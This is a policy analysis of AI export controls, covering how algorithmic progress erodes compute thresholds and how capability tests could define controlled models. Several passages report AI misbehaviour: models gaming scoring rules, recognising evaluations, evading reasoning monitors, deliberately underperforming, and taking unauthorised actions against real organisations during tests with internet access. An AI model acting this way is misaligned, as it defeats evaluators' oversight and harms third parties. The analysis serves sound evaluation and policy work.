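A government that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has in mind a level of capability that takes about 10^26 operations to reach when the rule comes out. As developers improve their network designs, data and training methods, they reach the same level with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold no longer covers some models as capable as those it once did. The speed of this threshold erosion depends on gains in algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs for a given level of performance.

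If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves at a regular interval, the amount needed after time *t* is:

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the compute needed at the start and *h* is the halving time. If C₀ is 10^26 FLOP and *h* is eight months, the compute needed halves three times in two years, to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Many researchers quote a yearly gain instead of a halving time. A threefold yearly gain reduces the compute needed to a ninth in two years, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A tenfold yearly gain, which is near the middle of the newer estimates, reduces it to 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

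ECCN 4E091 stayed in the US regulations for 22 months. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every eight months, a model at the entry's original threshold could have been matched with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the day BIS removed the entry.

### The eight-month baseline

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The results measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Their starting point was a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

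L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if one parameter in 2022 were worth several in 2015, and worked out from the data how fast the effective value of each had grown. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add to give the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

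Their preferred version of the model gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. After two years, matching performance that originally took 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the fast end of that range and 3.1 × 10^25 at the slow end.

Ho and colleagues had doubts about their own estimate because it implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, and they never saw a gain that large directly in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that developers could use modern methods to make extremely small models match much larger ones. Parker Whitfill later objected that they had assumed every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower, or make it faster.

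### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and removed one innovation at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes still left the total below 100-fold.

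The missing gains appeared when the Transformer and the LSTM were each trained at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how gains can grow with scale, using an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it 1,000-fold at 10^25 FLOP.

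Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. The total gain since 2012 came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. It had three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers;
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data;
- 2.6-fold from everything else.

An export control official needs to know how far the compute requirement will fall after the threshold takes effect, and the switch to Transformers was a one-time gain. The other two gains multiply to a little under tenfold, or only about 1.5-fold a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point with a series of modern models that seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a recent Transformer.

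On this evidence, a threshold might erode slowly for years and then lose much of its meaning when someone finds a new design. The loss could be greatest for the largest training runs, the ones a 10^26 threshold covers. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by a factor of at least 10,000.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest of both gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

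They suggest several reasons why their rate is lower than Ho and colleagues' rate. Some improvements only help in larger models, and the experiment left out synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

### Faster estimates from recent models

None of these studies measures the effect of post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pre-training. Studies that compare finished models include at least part of that effect and find much faster progress.

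*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability score falls. It uses models released between March 2023 and September 2025, with scores from Artificial Analysis's index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and training compute figures mostly from Epoch AI. For each score, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach it so far. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 20, in March 2023, and the compute needed for that score then fell by a factor of 8.6 a year.

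Across all levels, the median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A few models can distort these results, as the highest figure shows. Grok-3 was the first to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. xAI had probably used more compute than it needed, since algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Scher's own estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

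One commenter on Scher's post argued that the method was unreliable, and that newer models may score well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks or because test questions leaked into the training data. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress, and made a forecast for the following year that implied a gain of about 13-fold.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has also raised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter article giving his personal opinion, he puts the gain at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes that a tenfold rate would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and can see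 its unpublished results, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The table applies each rate to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months | 4.1 × 10^25 |
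| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho's 2026 estimate | All training, personal judgement | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Scher, median | Finished models' scores, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Scher, weighted average | Finished models' scores, 2023–2025 | 60× | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

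### Why the estimates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers hold fixed. Loss measures general skill at predicting text, and training a model on mathematics or programming can improve its scores in those subjects much faster than its loss. The level of performance matters too. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent, close to the best models of the time, halved in less than a month.

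Scher also distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to do something a model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better algorithms, for a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues allow for the same possibility in *GATE* (2025), their economic model of AI automation.

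Some of the compute that seems to be saved by training on another model's output was spent earlier, on training that other model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The 4E091 note on generated data would have slowed some of the threshold's erosion, but not when the teacher was an open-weight model.

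Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they move some computation from training to use. Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen team, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

For export controls, the relevant kind of progress is catch-up. A foreign developer trying to match a controlled model will use whatever data, post-training methods and open-weight teacher models it can get. The slower estimates leave out much of this, so they are better treated as a lower bound than a forecast. Scher's estimates come closer to measuring catch-up, but a handful of models can change them greatly. A gain of threefold to tenfold a year seems a reasonable working assumption, with faster erosion possible for skills that respond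 well to post-training.

The August 2026 release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Fable 5 on Cybergym, although its pre-training used less than a tenth of the compute in the old US threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the compute used.

### The falling price of using a model

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That cost is the price of running a finished model, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training compute, such as cheaper chips, more efficient software and competition between suppliers.

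Price estimates also vary. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. Counting only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices left a fall of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

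Training compute can rise while running costs fall, as when a developer trains a small model on extra text to make it cheap to run. An official who mistook the 13-fold price decline for the rate of threshold erosion would conclude that 6 × 10^23 FLOP was enough to match a 10^26 FLOP model after two years. The price does affect how many people could afford to use a model once they had its weights.

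### More models above a fixed line

Better algorithms let capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while growing budgets and cheaper computing push more models above it. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross various thresholds. They assumed the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40 per cent of it going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. They divided the training share between large and small models as developers had from 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median forecasts for the total number of models, with 90 per cent intervals in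 brackets.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks about right so far, given Epoch AI's count of 33 to 55 models by about mid-2025. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks too high. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 put only three models above that level, which is the lowest number in the forecast range, and no known training run had used more compute than Grok 4's by July 2026. Unpublished training runs could make the true number higher.

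Spending on compute kept growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*. Less of the money than expected seems to have gone into very large training runs. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Kumar and Manning had assumed that developers would keep dividing compute between large and small models as before. The GPT-5 article predicted that training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6, so the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may yet catch up with the forecast.

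Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, so a licensing office could plan its staffing around that number.

### Leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why old capabilities spread at the same time as new ones develop. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money a developer spends on training compute. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both raise the performance that a given sum buys.

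Better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. A method that lets a small company match last year's best model usually also lets the largest companies build a better one.

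Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in a few large companies and then spread. Suppose a model can find serious software flaws once it passes a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first. Later a medium-sized company can afford to reach it, and eventually so can an individual. By then the biggest spender has models with abilities that nobody else's have.

Recent data are consistent with both effects. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The top score on Epoch AI's combined capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

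Pilz and colleagues note some exceptions. Leaders lose their advantage if further gains in performance stop being useful, and they may extend it by keeping their best methods secret. A leader that publishes its weights lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it. A lead may also help little where attack is easier than defence, since a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

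### Should the threshold fall or rise?

A government might control weights to stop a particular dangerous capability from spreading, or to keep its developers ahead of foreign ones. The two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

To contain a fixed capability, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 after about two years and to 10^24 after about four. It would soon cover models that are already widespread. Kumar and Manning's historical data include 19 models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 is also above that level. Once an open-weight model has the capability, licences for closed models at the same level achieve little. The threshold can therefore only delay the capability's spread. Pilz and colleagues think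 this delay is valuable because governments can use it to prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

To protect a lead, the threshold has to rise with the frontier. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over the decade before Kumar and Manning's study. On that trend, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need to rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. Known models have not kept up with the trend. In July 2026, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the old American threshold.

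A rising threshold also removes controls on models that are still dangerous but have become common. The United States did much the same with computers in 2000, when it raised the limit past machines with dozens of known military uses.

The two aims also imply different views of the growing number of models above a fixed line. If the concern is a particular capability, most of these models should be controlled, because better algorithms make a typical 10^26 model more capable each year, and the rule's mistakes are the dangerous models it misses below the line. If the concern is the lead, foreign developers will be able to match many of the models above the line, and requiring licences for those loses sales without protecting the lead.

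A government could write a falling threshold into the rule, which would avoid the delays of amending it each time, but it would have to choose the rate in advance. Across Ho's 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should fall to between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP after two years. The lower figure is less than half of what the StarCoder programming model took to train in 2023. To find the right point within that range, officials would have to test models to identify those that have the capability, then see how little compute the most efficient of them used.

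## Can capability evaluations define a controlled item?

Anyone with a model's files and enough hardware can test what the model does, without the training records needed to apply a compute threshold. A test result is also a more direct indication of danger than a parameter count. But a score depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so a control list entry based on capability would have to specify both the procedure and the threshold score.

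### What the entry would have to specify

The drafters would need to settle six things:

- the task, such as finding or reproducing security flaws;
- the test set, meaning the exact problems and their edition;
- the amount of elicitation, including the number of attempts, any further training and the treatment of refusals;
- the tools the model may use;
- the score at which control begins, and how testers calculate it;
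- who runs the test.

The entry below fills in these points for cyber capability. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

An illustrative entry would control the weights of any model that triggers at least 80 per cent of a reference set of 500 known security flaws. For each flaw, the model receives the program's source code and a short description of the flaw, then writes an input to trigger it. A laboratory approved by the licensing authority runs the test and replaces the 500 flaws every January. The laboratory removes trained refusals and may train the model further on a practice set for up to 1,000 chip-hours. During the test, the model has a command line and a debugger but no internet connection, and it gets five attempts at each flaw. A flaw counts towards the score if the model triggers it at least once.

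DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good trial case because DeepSeek publishes the model's results on Cybergym, a test with a similar task. If its scores on the reference set matched those on Cybergym, the August 2026 release, at 83.3 per cent, would fall under the entry, while the earlier preview, at 52.7 per cent, would not. Neither parameter count nor pre-training compute would distinguish the two versions. A public-domain exclusion would exempt both because DeepSeek has published the weights, but a closed model with the same scores as the August release would need a licence.

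Other models are much closer to the line. In DeepSeek's results, Kimi K3 scores exactly 80.0 and the July release of V4-Flash scores 76.7. Any test set is a sample of the flaws a model might meet, so some of the difference between two scores is chance. For a success rate *p* on *n* flaws, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate of 0.8 on 500 flaws, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between V4-Flash's score and the threshold. Halving the margin would take 2,000 flaws. The drafters could instead treat the measured score as decisive, much as the machine-tool entry treats the average of five machines.

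DeepSeek's own figures would not be enough to classify V4-Flash, because DeepSeek did not test the model under the conditions in the entry. Five attempts at each flaw and some practice might raise its score above 80 per cent.

### The case for measuring capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold. Risk thresholds set how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

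Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide individual cases. They use training compute only as a first filter, as in Koessler's paper with Heim. They would make capability the main trigger for additional safety measures, because it is a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

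They also describe how to choose the threshold. Officials or companies first decide how much risk is acceptable. They then trace the steps by which a model could contribute to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable. The score of 80 per cent in the illustrative entry has no such reasoning behind it. To justify it, officials would have to explain what an attacker could do with a model that scores 80 per cent but not with one that scores 60. GAO asked for this kind of explanation when the government kept raising the thresholds for computers.

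Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on a model's capability, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. They found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a model could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict. This is less of a problem for export controls, because the entry only has to identify the models that need a licence, and officials can consider the buyer and the destination when they review the application.

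A capability threshold also covers efficient small models. V4-Flash is far below the two-trillion-parameter line in China's draft, but a threshold of 75 per cent on Cybergym would include it. Better algorithms do not weaken a capability threshold either, because a model that reproduces 80 per cent of the flaws has the same ability whether its developer used 10^26 FLOP or a hundredth of that.

### How much help the model gets

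Scores can change a great deal with the amount of elicitation. OpenAI's o1, for example, did far better with 1,000 attempts at each mathematics problem than with one. A smaller difference in the test rules can also determine whether a model needs a licence.

Whether a model exceeds a capability threshold can depend on how repeated attempts are scored. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average score would be about 50 per cent. Counting a task as solved after one success in six attempts would raise the score to about 67 per cent. With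 a threshold of 60 per cent, GPT-5 would need a licence if one success per task were enough, but not if all attempts were averaged.

Testers also choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the steps of a task. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the main test. Two competent laboratories could choose different scaffolds and get different scores for the same model.

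An exporter who wants to avoid a licence has a reason to do this work badly. The MTCR's maximum-range rule has no counterpart for models, so the illustrative entry sets a fixed budget of 1,000 chip-hours and five attempts. This makes the result easier to repeat, but a foreign government that obtained the weights could use far more of both. A larger budget would better reflect what that government could achieve, but would make the test slower and more expensive for every exporter.

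Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many such cases in the evaluation of GPT-5. METR searches for them with software and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious runs and agree on any changes to the scores. An entry would need rules for these cases too, because an exporter and an official could disagree about whether a shortcut counts as success.

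### Who runs the test?

Having the exporter run the evaluation costs least, but the exporter has an interest in the result. An outside tester needs access to the model, and sometimes to company secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed information that could help other developers. A licensing office that received a report redacted in this way would have to trust the tester.

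Tests of hacking ability can also do damage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes two cases from the summer of 2026. In one, the testing company Irregular misconfigured an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which gave the model internet access. The model broke into another company's system and made unauthorised changes. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off important safeguards. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

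A test that removes a model's refusals needs a secure laboratory, which many small exporters don't have. Approving a few laboratories to run these tests would make testing safer and the results more consistent. Exporters would also no longer classify their own products.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a machine tool, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

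A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether it follows its instructions when it believes nobody is watching. In a capability test, this recognition cannot give the model a skill it lacks, but it could still affect the score, for instance if the model became more cautious and refused part of the task. Models can also deliberately score below their ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one.

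Removing refusals and training the model further on similar tasks would deal with some of these problems, which is another reason for condition 3 in the illustrative entry. A licensing officer can be fairly confident in a score above the threshold once reviewers have ruled out cheating, but a score below it shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the methods and budget they had.

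### Tests that become too easy

Phan and colleagues designed the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) to be very difficult, and the best model at the time scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, so the comparison is not exact, but a threshold of 50 per cent would have looked remote in early 2025, and the leading models would have passed it less than two years later.

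Many tests stop distinguishing between strong models even sooner. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks on which the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5.

Whether saturation matters depends on the purpose of the control. If officials have good reason to think that a model becomes dangerous once it can reproduce 80 per cent of the flaws, that threshold still identifies dangerous models when all the leading ones score 99 per cent, just as 300 km is still a dangerous range for a missile. But a government that wants to protect its developers' lead needs to tell the leading models apart, and a saturated test can't do that. The test would need harder problems every year or two. A ranking, such as the top-ten test in China's October draft, avoids a fixed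 score but still needs a test that separates the models.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores rank models but do not measure how much better one is than another. A rise from 80 to 85 per cent may reflect a small improvement or a very large one, depending on the remaining questions. Officials can use a ranking to decide which models are above an existing threshold, but not to decide how far to raise the threshold or which score on a new, harder test corresponds to 80 per cent on the old one.

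### Results arrive late

A capability test can only be run on a finished model, so companies cannot plan around it as early as they can with a compute threshold. Forecasts from smaller models are a poor substitute, since Owen's predictions for individual tasks were off by about 18 percentage points. A company that expects its model to score 70 on a test with a threshold of 80 could not rule out needing a licence.

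Testing also takes time. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check for cheating. METR does not measure every notable model, and its May 2026 list had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Each significant update to a model would need a new test, because the gap between V4-Pro's preview and its August release came from changes to the same basic model. Some transfers would also happen before there is a final test result, for example when a company trains a model in data centres in two countries and copies unfinished weights between them. The entry would need a separate rule for unfinished models, probably based on training compute.

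### Publishing the test or keeping it secret

If a government publishes its test, exporters can use it to classify their models and foreign licensing offices can reproduce the results. But the problems and answers may then end up in training data and raise scores without a similar rise in ability. Export control also gives developers an unusual incentive to lower their models' scores. A developer could train a model to fail the published problems while keeping most of its wider hacking ability, and a buyer could restore what was lost. Nvidia did something comparable when it designed the A800 chip so that it would not meet one condition of the US control list entry.

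A secret test is harder to prepare for, but exporters can't use it to classify their own models, so they would have to submit each model and wait for an answer. Keeping the test secret is also difficult, because whoever runs the model could save the problems it is given. METR runs open-weight models only through suppliers that agree not to retain its private tasks. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the tester needs a similar promise from the developer.

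Under the illustrative entry, the authority could publish the method, the threshold and a practice set, but keep the test problems secret and replace them each January. A developer that scored 30 per cent on the practice set could be fairly sure that it needed no licence, while one that scored 75 per cent would go to an approved laboratory. The laboratory would have to show that each year's problems were as hard as the previous year's, because a change in difficulty would change the effective threshold without anyone deciding to do so.

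### A threshold in hours

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by measuring ability in units of human working time. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that the model would have a 50 per cent chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the work, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

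The fitted curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. A control entry would therefore have to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours.

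A time horizon in hours is easier to interpret than a percentage on a particular exam, and METR can add harder tasks without changing the unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time at seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a threshold meant to stay level with the leading models would have to rise about tenfold a year.

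The estimates are much less precise for individual models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable.

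*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to test how the horizons change when the times humans take to complete tasks are uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The table applies these figures to Opus 4.6 and a hypothetical control threshold of 16 hours.

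| Basis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 12 hours | No |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 5.3 to 66 hours | Uncertain |
| Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 5.2 to 28 hours | Uncertain |
| Failed human attempts included | 15 to 18 hours | Uncertain |

The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. The time horizon is therefore more useful for judging how fast a threshold becomes outdated than for deciding whether one model has crossed it.

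Revising the test also changes the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out others partly because their developers no longer offered them. The new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that a revision could still move a model across a legal threshold.

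A model's time horizon in hours depends on which tasks are tested. METR's main set covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. In its November tests, models did worse on work that needs judgement. They had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

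Ordinary work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two sets of figures describe different tasks, so the gap does not make METR's measurements wrong. But an official could not assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon would do 27 hours' worth of work in a weapons programme or a hacking unit. A control entry would need its own tasks for each danger, and enough people with the right skills to establish how long humans take to do them.

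### The classified threshold of June 2026

Regulators had not yet used capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024. The United States ordered one, though not for exports, on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

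The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The public text gives only two of the six things a capability entry would have to specify, the general subject of the tasks and the official in charge. The test problems, elicitation, tools and score are not public.

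The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of its standards institute. The department already had a testing unit, CAISI, which evaluates models before release and publishes information about their capabilities. In June, Gizmodo described CAISI as the federal government's main AI testing unit.

Under the order, a covered model does not need a licence. Officials had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

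- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The first of these resembles the procedure for asking BIS to classify a product. It partly solves the problem of a secret threshold, since a developer can get an answer without seeing the test. But exporters usually need BIS's help only in difficult cases, whereas a developer would have to ask about any model that might be close to the threshold.

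The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statutory power or a new law. An export control entry would have a firmer legal basis, because of the Export Control Reform Act, but would apply only to exports, not to releases within the United States.

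### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been completed by the deadline, but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including these three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

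Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The sources said that neither of the last two criteria was clearly defined. During the government's 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees would have limited access to it.

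This definition seems to differ from the one in the order, which uses a cyber-capability threshold and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. An open-weight model could exceed the classified threshold and still fall outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The exclusion would make more sense for an export licence, for the same reason that control lists exempt public-domain software.

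Companies outside the meeting complained that they could not tell whether the framework applied to them. Nolan found that even firms working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Stan notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

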